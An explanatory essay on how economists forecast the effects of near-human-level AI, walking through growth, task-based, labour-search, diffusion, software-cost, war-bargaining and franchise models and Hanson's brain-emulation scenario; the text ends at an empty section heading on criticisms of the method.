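# Forecasting the Consequences of Near-Human-Level AI for Economy and Society

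## What is being forecast, and the three stages of the work

Near-human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most, though not all, economically valuable human work about as well as people do. Researchers, many of them economists, try to forecast how many people would still have jobs in a society with such AI, what those jobs would pay, how fast the economy would grow, who would receive the income, how firms would organise themselves, and who would hold political power. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal name nine "grand challenges" for this research, including economic growth, income distribution, decision-making power, flows of information and human well-being.

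Much of this work sets aside the question of when the technology will arrive. In September 2025 the organisers of a conference at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, asked economists to "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists" and work out what follows for their own subject. They had in mind AI at least as good as the best human minds in almost every field of thought, a stronger assumption than near-human-level AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise the sixteen resulting studies in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. Several focus on the labour market. Athey and Morton look at countries that import AI from a few dominant firms, and find that workers there could lose jobs and purchasing power at the same time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could make central decision-making more efficient than markets,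 which would make it very important who controls the AI.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasting that AI will be able to do accountants' work is different from forecasting that accountants will lose their jobs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three events that people often confuse. A capability exists as soon as any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects become measurable on a large scale, in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

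Decades can pass between the first event and the last. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came twenty to forty years after the sector first used electric power. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI. Software reaches its users almost at once over the internet, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The warning is sound, although the ChatGPT figure is the weakest of these points because signing up for a chatbot takes much less time than reorganising a firm around one.

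Distinguishing the three events resolves some disputes between forecasters. Computer scientists typically forecast capabilities, while economists typically forecast economic effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that if one forecaster expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across most work, by 2030, and another expects no major effect on labour until 2045, both may be right. Governments should also watch different events for different policies. Safety measures have to respond to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it. Policy on jobs and education can respond to economic signs, which leave more time to adjust.

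The gap between the events is clear in late 2026. AI use has grown rapidly, yet new claims for US unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest in the history of the series, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026); economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect one more such year before AI displaces workers in larger numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible readings of data that show little effect so far. AI's economic effects may stay small, or a far larger change may have only just begun, and the two possibilities call for very different policies.

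### Models, parameters and a small example

A model, in this kind of research, is a simplified description of how some quantities depend on others, often in the form of equations. A one-line model of AI's effect on the economy might look like this:

gain in output = labour share × share of human work that AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits; the rest goes to owners of capital as profits, rents and interest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) as labour compensation divided by output in current dollars. It belongs in the formula because labour is only part of the cost of production. If workers receive 60 percent of income, a technology that affects a tenth of their work affects 6 percent of the economy. Measures of the share differ.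 The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives an official US figure, whereas Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent, the conventional US value.

The four quantities on the right of the formula are parameters, numbers that someone must take from data or assume before the model gives any result. Choosing them so that the model matches known facts is called calibration, and it involves more judgement than the word suggests. Korinek and colleagues, who work with a much larger model, set the share of human work that AI affected in mid-2026 at 0.14. They took the figure from records of the job tasks for which people use Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, whose own institute published their paper. They used survey data to estimate the share of that work actually done with AI. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, or 32 percent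 if larger firms count for more, but those firms used it on few tasks, and not every time the task came up, so the economists chose 0.10. They drew on field trials and leading firms for the gain per task, which they put at 0.30 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, where 0.45 means about 57 percent more work from the same inputs. With a gain per task of 0.35 and the other values, the one-line model gives a gain in output of about 0.3 percent, which would be easy to miss in national statistics.

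No survey can supply the values for 2030, so Korinek and colleagues use scenarios. A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions and their consequences, sometimes with a probability attached. They don't assign probabilities to theirs. The table gives their assumptions, then the results of the one-line model and of their full model.

| 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
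| Share of that work done with AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task (logarithmic) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| One-line model, labour share 0.60 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.144 |
| Full model: GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

Each of the three assumptions at most triples between the modest and extreme columns, but the one-line formula multiplies them, so its result grows twentyfold. Moderate disagreement about each input can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the outcome. The full model gives larger gains throughout, partly because in that model AI raises the return on capital and the economy responds by adding more capital. Including this response is a choice about the model's structure, and estimating the one-line formula's parameters more carefully would not have revealed its effect.

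The one-line formula gives the rise in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It holds the number of workers and machines fixed, so any extra output comes from using them better. Korinek and colleagues assume that total factor productivity would grow by 1 percent a year without AI, so the formula's gain of about 3 percent in the substantial scenario equals about three years of growth without AI.

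The result is a conditional forecast: if AI can affect 30 percent of human work by 2030, and people use it for 40 percent of that work with the stated gain per task, then output will be about 3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The forecaster does not have to believe that the condition will be met. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can still check the reasoning that leads from AI to the economy, and most of the dispute is about that reasoning. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how fast AI will advance. Conditional questions are also more useful to officials. As Sarma and colleagues note, knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would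 change that chance. However, nobody can test a conditional forecast directly unless its condition comes true.

### Hanson's proposal

The clearest statement of how to produce such forecasts in stages is *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a George Mason University research proposal that Robin Hanson wrote in May 2015. Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years writing AI software, first addressed it to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the work in June 2016. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* describes a three-year grant of $264,525, increased to $277,435 in 2017.

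Hanson begins by dividing the subject in four ways, and says where his own project falls in each:

- A researcher can study the paths that lead to AI, or the consequences once it arrives. Hanson chose the consequences, both during and after the transition.
- One actor or tight coalition may dominate the outcome (a "unipolar" scenario), or many independent actors may shape it (a "multipolar" one). He chose the multipolar case.
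- The first AI at human level might be an emulation of a human brain, the product of a sudden breakthrough in design, or the result of a steady accumulation of software tools. He chose accumulated software.
- Analysis can be positive, meaning that it predicts what is likely to happen, or normative, meaning that it recommends what people should do. His was to be mostly positive.

Hanson admits that these choices leave out a lot, and asks only that they cover "a non-trivial fraction of interesting cases". They also give the project its central assumption that human-level AI will be much like familiar software, with similar patterns of cost and value, and that no single actor will control how it is made or used.

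Hanson planned in the first year to collect the best available models of software cost and productivity. Such models relate a program's cost and value to parameters like the range of tasks it must handle, the number of earlier attempts at something similar, and how much its surroundings vary. Cost includes writing the program, testing it, extending it and adapting it to new settings. Where no suitable software model existed, he would borrow one from a related industry.

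In the second year, Hanson would make the forecasts. He would choose a way to describe near-human-level AI in terms of the parameters of the collected models, then apply the models to it. He singled out the use of AI to engineer more software of the same kind, presumably because cheaper software engineering would also lower the cost of the next system. Combining the results with standard knowledge of larger technical and social systems should yield forecasts about many aspects of society. In the third year, he would refine the results into detailed conclusions for technical audiences, simpler summaries for everyone else, and perhaps a book.

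Hanson's blog post about the award, *AI As Software Grant*, describes the link between the first two years more concretely. He wanted to turn decades of experience with software into rough "production functions", formulas that give a producer's output for a given set of inputs. He would then use standard economic models to work out what happens as such a software sector slowly grows to take over the economy. His baseline assumption was that software does not fundamentally change. Anyone who expected AI to differ from past software could state the difference in the language of economists or software engineers, and Hanson would try to adjust the analysis to fit. This is a strength of the approach because it turns a vague objection ("AI will be nothing like that") into a different value for some parameter.

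It works only if the parameters can express the difference, though. Open Philanthropy's main worry about the grant was that the scenario might turn out to have been foreseeably very unlikely, for example because advanced AI proved very different from other software. It accepted the risk because it wanted many scenarios analysed and thought other people could copy the method. A commenter on Hanson's post raised a more specific difficulty. Software today counts as capital, a machine that workers use, but an AI that does a worker's whole job is closer to labour. A model that keeps the two categories strictly apart cannot describe the change from one to the other. Korinek and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling output as the result of many separate tasks, each of which either labour or capital can perform.

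Unlike most economists, Hanson thought the work should start with a broad, mostly qualitative search through possible consequences. He had just finished *The Age of Em*, an analysis of a society of brain emulations, and had found that this approach gave the most insight for the effort. Formal models were slower and narrower. They would eventually have an important place, but the first job was to make sure that nobody had overlooked a basic consideration. He expected the transition to human-level software to be easier to forecast than the transition to emulations. A partial brain emulation is worth very little, so the change to a world of emulations would be abrupt, whereas software below the human level is already worth a lot.

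The 2026 work of Korinek and colleagues follows much the same sequence but uses explicit equations. They used existing accounts of how tasks combine into output, how unemployed people find jobs, and how research drives growth. They described AI through five quantities, the three in the table plus the share of AI use that replaces workers and the number of new tasks that appear for people. They then wrote a technical paper for specialists, while Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets the public enter their own assumptions and see the resulting economy. Critics can change any number and run the model again. The tradeoff is that the model leaves out politics, catastrophes, business cycles and rapid progress in robotics, and it stops at 2030. Hanson's plan could have included most of this, but readers would have had no equations for checking his conclusions.

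## Collecting models from economics and social science

Hanson planned to spend his first year collecting models, which is much easier in some subjects than in others. Economists and software engineers have equations supported by decades of data. Political scientists and sociologists have many theories about who holds power and why states fight, but few are quantitative. The table lists seven kinds of model a forecaster might collect.

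| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based production | Which tasks machines can do and at what cost; how well one task can make up for another | Output, wages, labour share | National accounts by industry |
| Semi-endogenous growth | Amount of research; how fast ideas get harder to find | Growth of productivity | Research spending and productivity records |
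| Search and matching | Job-seekers, vacancies, rate at which people leave jobs | Unemployment | Monthly surveys of households and employers |
| Logistic diffusion | Ceiling, speed and midpoint of the spread | Share of users in each year | Surveys of use; histories of older technologies |
| Software cost | Size and type of program | Months of programmers' work | Records of finished projects |
| Bargaining before war | Chances of winning, costs of fighting | Whether a lasting peaceful deal exists | Histories of wars; indices of national strength |
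| Concession under threat of revolt | Incomes, damage that a revolt would do | Whether an elite shares power | Histories of voting rights and inequality |

### Task-based production

Task-based models divide production into separate tasks and give each task to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998. In the simplified form that Aghion, Jones and Jones present in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, it is

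Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, each X is the amount of one task that gets done, and each α is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1. A unit of a task takes one unit of labour (L) before automation and one unit of capital (K) afterwards, so the formula reduces to Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is now the combined weight of the automated tasks and also capital's share of income.

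If A grows at a rate g, output per person grows at g/(1−α) in the long run. This is faster than g because some of the extra output is invested in machines, which produce still more output. If g is 1 percent, output per person grows 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks by weight (α = 1/3), and 10 percent when they do nine tenths (α = 9/10).

This prediction does not fit the past. People have been automating work for at least two hundred years, so growth and capital's share should have kept rising, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

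Economists have repaired the model in two ways. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did so by adding new tasks. In their account, automation displaces workers from old tasks, while new tasks in which people have the advantage bring labour back in, an effect they call reinstatement. If displacement and reinstatement proceed at the same pace, capital's share of income stays constant. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they infer the two effects from industry data and attribute the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

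Aghion and colleagues instead changed the way tasks combine. With equally weighted tasks, their formula is

Y = A × [average of X^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

The new parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Zeira's formula is the case where σ equals 1. When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes for each other, and the ones that machines make cheap take up a shrinking share of spending, as food has since farming was mechanised. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines end up doing almost all the tasks, yet growth is steady and workers still receive about two thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

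Near-human-level AI is most likely to invalidate the assumption behind reinstatement. New tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and AI that can do most existing work may be able to do most new work as soon as that work appears. Korinek and colleagues allow for this by varying the number of new tasks for people. In their modest scenario, people gain one new task for every two that AI automates, and in their extreme scenario they gain none.

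The tasks people do change over time, which also makes it hard to state how capable an AI is. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, point out that machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800. A forecast about AI that does "80 percent of human tasks" therefore needs to specify the year from which those tasks are taken.

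### What happens when half the tasks become free

An example economy has no machines, and its people divide their time equally among many equally important tasks. The amount of each task done and total output both start at 1. AI then makes half of the tasks free, so everyone can have as much of them as they like. How far can output rise?

The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5, because total output is then 1 divided by the average of 1/X. Before AI, that average is 1. For the free tasks, X becomes unlimited and 1/X falls to zero, which halves the average and doubles output. If the people who used to do those tasks move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many workers, so X rises to 2, the average falls to a quarter, and output reaches 4.

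When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the scarcest task sets total output. Free tasks add nothing on their own. The entire gain comes from the workers who move, so output can at most double. When σ is 1, plenty of one task can always make up for a shortage of another, and output has no ceiling. For elasticities below 1, the general formula for the ceiling is

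[1/(1−β)]^(1/(1−σ))

where β is the share of tasks that AI makes free. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same term for the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks.

Real AI will be cheap but not free. The next table shows total output when AI does 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much of each automated task as people did, and the displaced workers have moved to other tasks.

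| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 14 | 45 | No ceiling |

At elasticities of 0.5 or less, extending AI to more tasks adds a lot, while improving it at tasks it already does soon adds almost nothing. If AI makes nine tenths of the tasks free instead of half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 4 to 100. This matters for near-human-level AI because, by definition, some tasks remain for people. The forecast depends heavily on how many remain and how much the economy needs them.

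Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, which they base on indirect evidence. Many economists have estimated how easily capital as a whole substitutes for labour as a whole. That elasticity should be higher than the one between tasks, because it also reflects firms handing tasks over to machines. The average estimate in one review is 0.3, and recent studies give 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also look at spending on computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted their spending towards it.

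This is good evidence about past machines, which left a great deal for people to do, but weaker evidence about AI that can take on many of the remaining tasks. Estimates based on occupations also vary more, and Korinek and colleagues, who use 0.5, acknowledge that some are above 1. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this question of how seriously bottlenecks constrain growth.

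### Growth from research

Models of tasks usually take the general level of technology as given. Charles Jones's semi-endogenous growth model of 1995 explains where it comes from:

growth rate of A = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

Here A is the stock of ideas, R is the amount of research, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Jones takes φ to be below 1 as well, so each further percentage gain in A takes more research than the last. Steady growth therefore requires ever more research.

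In Korinek and colleagues' model of an economy without AI, research spending rises by about 4.8 percent a year. They multiply this growth rate by 0.35, which they base on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others of how much harder ideas have become to find, and get growth in ideas of about 1.7 percent a year. With the same figure, permanently doubling research would eventually make the stock of ideas about 27 percent larger, but its growth rate would return to where it started.

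In the past, the supply of researchers and the money to pay them limited R. AI that can do research would remove much of that limit, because R could then grow as fast as people can build computers. The equation would still work, but its results would be very different, as models linking AI progress to economic growth show.

### Finding a new job

In the example of the free tasks, displaced workers moved to other work at once. Search-and-matching models describe how long this takes. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for developing them. Their core is a matching function, which gives the number of hires from the number of people searching and the number of vacancies. Korinek and colleagues use this form:

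H = χ × S × V / (S^ι + V^ι)^(1/ι)

H is hires per month, S is search effort, V is vacancies, χ is the efficiency of the process, and ι controls how much a shortage of searchers or vacancies reduces hiring. Hires can never exceed either the number of searchers or the number of vacancies.

When the flows into and out of unemployment balance, the unemployment rate is q/(q+f), where q is the share of workers who leave a job each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find one. With the US values that Korinek and colleagues use, 0.92 percent and about 23 percent, unemployment is 3.8 percent. If finding a job took twice as long, it would be a little over 7 percent. Their model also accounts for the difficulty of changing occupation. US household surveys suggest that about one in seven people who find a job move between office-type work and other work. To match this, they make searching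 for a job in the other category only 17 percent as effective as searching in one's own.

These models describe delays well, but they assume that employers somewhere want to hire people. In the version by Korinek and colleagues, total demand for workers always returns to its normal level, and AI changes only where people work and how many are between jobs. A forecaster who starts from such a model will predict temporary unemployment however capable the AI is, because AI in the model cannot fill the new vacancies.

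### Diffusion and software costs

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The logistic curve has this shape:

share of users at time t = ceiling / (1 + e^(−κ × (t − midpoint)))

where κ sets the speed. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the United States in 1957 and found that farmers adopted it faster where it was more profitable.

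The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share of suitable work done with AI rises from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 40 percent at the start of 2030. Curves with ceilings of 100 percent and 50 percent can both pass through these two points, but by 2035 the first reaches about 90 percent while the second has almost levelled off at 50 percent. AI systems also improve every few months, whereas hybrid corn changed little as it spread, so both the ceiling and the speed of adoption are likely to change during the forecast period.

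Software cost models are closest to what Hanson had in mind. The best known is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 finished projects. Its basic form is

effort in person-months = a × (thousands of lines of code)^b

For a small team doing familiar work, a is 2.4 and b is 1.05, so a program of 100,000 lines takes about 300 person-months. For software that has to work within tight hardware and operating limits, the values are 3.6 and 1.20, and a program of the same length takes about 900 person-months. Because b is above 1, doubling a program's size more than doubles the work. In his George Mason University proposal, Hanson asks for some models that COCOMO's basic form leaves out, including models of how much productivity varies between engineers and between the tools they use. He does not name a particular cost model.

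COCOMO fits current AI badly. An AI system's abilities come mostly from training with large amounts of data and computing power, so the number of lines in its code is a poor guide to its cost. Once AI does the programming, a month of a human programmer's time also stops being a useful unit of cost. Hanson could replace both quantities, for instance with computing power and electricity, but he could then no longer use the decades of project records that made software models attractive.

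### Models of war and political power

None of the models so far covers whether AI makes war more likely. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* is the standard starting point. In its model, two states dispute something worth 1 in total. The challenger would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the challenger c₁ and the defender c₂. Both sides then prefer peace to war if the challenger gets a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Since war is always costly, such a deal always exists, and Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to reach it. Two of his answers are that states hide their true strength, and that a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to leave its rival alone later.

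Advanced AI could lead to war by shifting the balance of power. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. The challenger has a 60 percent chance of winning now, but only 30 percent once the defender has deployed advanced AI. Fighting now is worth 0.5 to the challenger. If it waits, the defender will later concede at most 0.4. Unless the shift is far off, the challenger does better to attack, even though a lasting deal would have been better for both.

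Researchers estimate p from histories of past wars and from indices of national strength, which combine measures such as soldiers, steel production and energy use. AI is likely to make these indices misleading, because a state's best AI systems may be unknown to its rivals or belong to a private company. This uncertainty makes forecasting harder and, in Fearon's model, makes war more likely, since states that misjudge each other's strength find it harder to agree.

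For political power inside a country, a forecaster could use the model in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, which Acemoglu published with James Robinson in 2000. They wanted to explain why European elites gave ordinary people the vote in the nineteenth century. In their account, the elite faced a threat of revolution. A promise of higher incomes would not have ended the threat, because the elite could have broken the promise once the crowds went home, whereas the vote was hard to take back. In simplified form, the threat is credible when

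(1 − d) × Y > M

where Y is national income, M is the part that the majority already receives, and d is the fraction that a revolution would destroy.

Suppose national income is 100, the majority receives 50, and a revolution would destroy 30 percent of the total. The majority would gain by revolting, because 70 would remain, so the elite has reason to share power. If automated policing raises the damage to 60 percent, only 40 would remain and the threat disappears. But AI may also reduce wages, and if the majority's income falls to 30, it would again gain by revolting. In this model, whether AI strengthens or weakens ordinary people therefore depends on how much the majority earns and how much a revolution would destroy, and a forecaster would have to estimate both.

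Its most vulnerable assumption is that a determined majority can always win. Historically, rulers needed large numbers of people to work, collect taxes and serve as soldiers, and those people could refuse. An elite with machines that could do all three would have much less to fear from the majority, however much the majority stood to gain.

### Why economics is better supplied

Economists can express very different things in money, and governments have published the figures for decades. Jones and Tonetti could use annual data for US private business going back to 1950, and a standard official dataset covers around 60 US industries from 1987 onward. Nobody has a comparable series for political power. Great-power wars and extensions of the vote are also rare, so there are few cases to estimate from.

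Accounting rules also give economic models a check that theories of status or legitimacy lack. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, wages and the return on capital must together absorb the whole gain in productivity, so a mistake about one shows up in the other.

The agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reflects the imbalance. They ask how AI might shift political power and international relations, but none of the seven groups of indicators they propose for tracking AI's effects measures political power. The international group, for example, covers trade prices and income gaps between countries.

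A collection of models is also likely to leave out theories that are hard to express as equations. Both political models above were included because they treat states and classes as bargainers with payoffs, as an economist would. Émile Durkheim's sociological theory of how the division of labour holds a society together bears directly on what happens if most people stop working, but it has no numerical parameters.

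### Does existing economics apply to AI?

Some critics think economists go wrong before they write any equations. *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training in economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean AI that can found and run companies, do research and learn new skills on its own, as ambitious adults do. This is a stronger assumption than near-human-level AI, because it leaves almost no task that only people can do.

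Byrnes objects to the words "labour" and "capital". Economists use them to separate people from everything else, and each word carries its own intuitions. They therefore class AI as capital, like injection-moulding machines, although in many respects it would behave more like labour. Byrnes also argues that the market for AGI could never reach an equilibrium price. A growing population does not run out of useful work, because there are always more companies to found and projects to attempt, and products get cheaper as firms gain experience in making them. AGI would have both properties, so making more of it would lower its cost without exhausting demand, and the cycle would repeat at explosive speed.

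An economist had already built a model with AI as labour more than twenty years earlier. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, starts from a standard growth equation:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U

In Hanson's model, M is ordinary computers, which make workers more productive, and K is all other capital. Labour, L, is the sum of human labour, H, and the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people, U. While such machines are too expensive, U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they become profitable, investors build as many as will earn back their cost, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices. If computer prices halve every two years and the other parameters take values Hanson considers conservative, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. People can still grow richer if they keep a constant share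 of the capital.

The complaint about labour and capital does not apply to Hanson's model or to the task-based models. Whether a model labels machines as labour or capital matters much less than whether they can replace workers in its equations and how quickly people can make more of them. However, the model of Korinek and colleagues has a related weakness, because it contains only one kind of capital and so treats AI chips and office buildings alike.

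The argument about equilibrium is also weak. As one commenter on the post observed, a market can balance supply and demand at every moment while the price keeps changing. In Hanson's model, machine labour has a price on every date, and that price keeps falling. One variation of the model includes the experience effect that Byrnes describes, in which technology improves as production accumulates. If human labour plays a small enough role in this variation, steady growth is impossible and growth accelerates without end. Standard economics can therefore produce Byrnes's feedback loop. Whether the loop would occur depends on parameters, including how soon chips and electricity run short. Byrnes expects people or AIs to design their way around any shortage, while the commenter expected the slowest step to hold everything back.

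Two of Byrnes's other points are stronger. He argues that GDP can be a poor measure of change. If a new technology is very cheap while regulation keeps other sectors expensive, the world may change enormously without much effect on GDP. The falling share of income that goes to computers is a mild example. He also argues that economics concentrates on trade that benefits both sides, although a strong enough party may do better by killing people and taking what they own. Growth models assume that property rights hold. In Hanson's model, for example, intelligent machines either belong to someone or repay the loans that paid for them. Redefining labour does not answer the objection about property rights. A forecaster who takes it seriously needs something closer to Fearon's model, with AI as one of the parties.

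Byrnes relies on conversations and a few published examples, so it is harder to establish whether economists in general share the blind spot. He complains that one of these examples, Acemoglu's forecast for the next ten years, assumes without discussion that AI will not go far beyond today's language models. Economists who replied to the post were divided. One professor agreed that colleagues tend to assume AI will always be a tool, and proposed classifying inputs as physical work and information processing instead of labour and capital. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about what AI will be able to do, and that economists who expected AGI would model it differently.

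### How the choice of model tilts the result

Hanson's paper illustrates how much the choice of model can matter. He reduces the weight of human labour in the economy from 0.25 to 0.241 and gives the difference to machines. The economy's doubling time then falls from 16 years to 14 in his main model, where technology improves at a fixed rate, but from 16 years to 13 months in a variation where technology improves with accumulated production. Both versions fit past growth equally well, so we cannot use past growth rates to choose between them.

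Even a single model can lead to opposite answers to what sounds like one question. Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past productivity growth came from automation. By one definition, none of it did, because a firm automates a task when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. But they also calculate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and workers kept improving as they did, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The gain comes after the switch, because the machines improve faster than workers do.

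The second calculation is more useful for forecasting AI, but its data are shaky. No statistical office records when firms automated each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the years, a step they call "heroic".

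## Applying many simple theories to one imagined society

If the choice of one model can skew a forecast this much, a researcher might prefer to use many simple models, as Hanson does in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines a single new technology, then asks what standard results from physics, economics and the study of organisations and societies imply about a world that has it.

The technology is brain emulation, in which a computer uses a detailed scan of a human brain to run a model of its cells and their connections. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the emulation, or "em", responds as the original brain would and can do the same jobs. Hanson told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the necessary computers, scans and cell models would probably exist within roughly a century.

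Hanson also assumes that people can copy ems and run them at different speeds. In his scenario, nobody understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks, so ems keep human minds and habits. Other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves plenty of work for ems. When no theory supplies a number he needs, Hanson picks the most likely or the simplest value. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, partly because that case is easier to analyse. He also assumes that nobody makes a special effort to steer the outcome. He explained in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that people need to know what is likely to happen if they do nothing before they can decide what to try to change.

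Hanson worked mostly in words because he believed, as he wrote in his George Mason University proposal, that simple theory finds the main considerations faster than formal models do. For example, his 2001 growth model took a whole paper to cover wages, growth and a few related quantities, while the book has thirty chapters on subjects from cooling pipes to swearing.

### From cheap copying to low wages

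Hanson's forecast of wages needs only supply and demand. The argument runs as follows:

1. Good lawyers are scarce today because people take decades to grow up and each one has to train separately. A firm could train one em as a lawyer and then make as many copies as it had computers to run them.
2. As long as a lawyer's wage exceeds the cost of running another copy, someone can profit by making one. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down.
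3. The cost of training hardly matters, because all the copies share it.
4. If one em were far better than any other, whoever controlled its copies could still charge a high price. The wage therefore falls all the way only when at least two productive ems compete for the same type of job.

This gives a formula for the wage in each type of job:

wage = cost of hardware and energy + (cost of training ÷ number of copies) + extra pay needed to attract a second competitor

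Suppose it costs $50,000 to run an em lawyer for a whole career and $500,000 to train it. A single copy would have to earn $550,000 to cover both, but if a thousand copies shared the training cost, each would have to earn $50,500, and with a million copies, $50,000.50. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once ems made from 1,000 different people were competing for jobs and 1,000 useful mental tweaks were available.

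If hardware is cheap, such a wage is far too low to feed and house a human, so people would have to live on shares, land, patents or charity. According to Hanson, the share of world income paid as wages would still rise, so a forecaster who watched only the labour share could miss that humans had stopped earning wages.

By the same reasoning, Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for the whole day, three times as long as a copy that does the same work and then ends.

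A worldwide limit on copying would break the chain at the second step, but Hanson thinks it would require intense surveillance. He expects a minimum wage in one country to drive business to other countries or encourage employers to hide copies. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason, rejects much of the book but accepts its main conclusion. He wrote on Econlib that intelligent machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people, and so would push wages down to subsistence.

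By the same argument, any AI that does a whole job as well as a person, and is cheap to copy, would have the same effect on that job as a copied brain. With near-human-level AI, however, some tasks remain for people, unlike in the book, where ems can do everything. The task-based models show how the remaining tasks could become scarce and well paid.

### Cities, firms and customs

Hanson reaches his other conclusions in a similar way, by taking a familiar pattern and changing the facts it applies to.

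| Field | Familiar pattern | Hanson's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals take time to travel | Fast ems must be close together to talk naturally |
| Urban economics | People gain from being near each other, but traffic limits the size of cities | Ems meet in virtual reality, so most of them live in a few enormous cities |
| Organisation theory | Trust makes it cheaper to work together | Copies of one person form a "clan" that shares finances, legal liability and political interests |
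| Economics of firms | Competition removes badly run firms | Firms are larger, better managed and less able to charge above cost |
| Sociology | Poorer societies tend to value work, order and religion more | Ems return to many of the values of farming societies |

Many of the conclusions depend on each other. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month and expects a mind to become too inflexible for work after a few centuries of experience. An em running at human speed would see the economy double thousands of times during its career, and its skills would keep going out of date. An em running a thousand times faster fits about 83 years of experience into a month, so Hanson takes this as the typical speed.

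That speed limits how far apart ems can live. If a person reacts in about a tenth of a second, an em at a thousand times human speed reacts in a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can go 15 kilometres and back. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the limit for a natural meeting. Ems therefore crowd together, and cooling pipes fill roughly half the volume of their cities. If the economy doubled every ten years instead, ems would have much less reason to run so fast or live so close together.

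### Criticisms of the method

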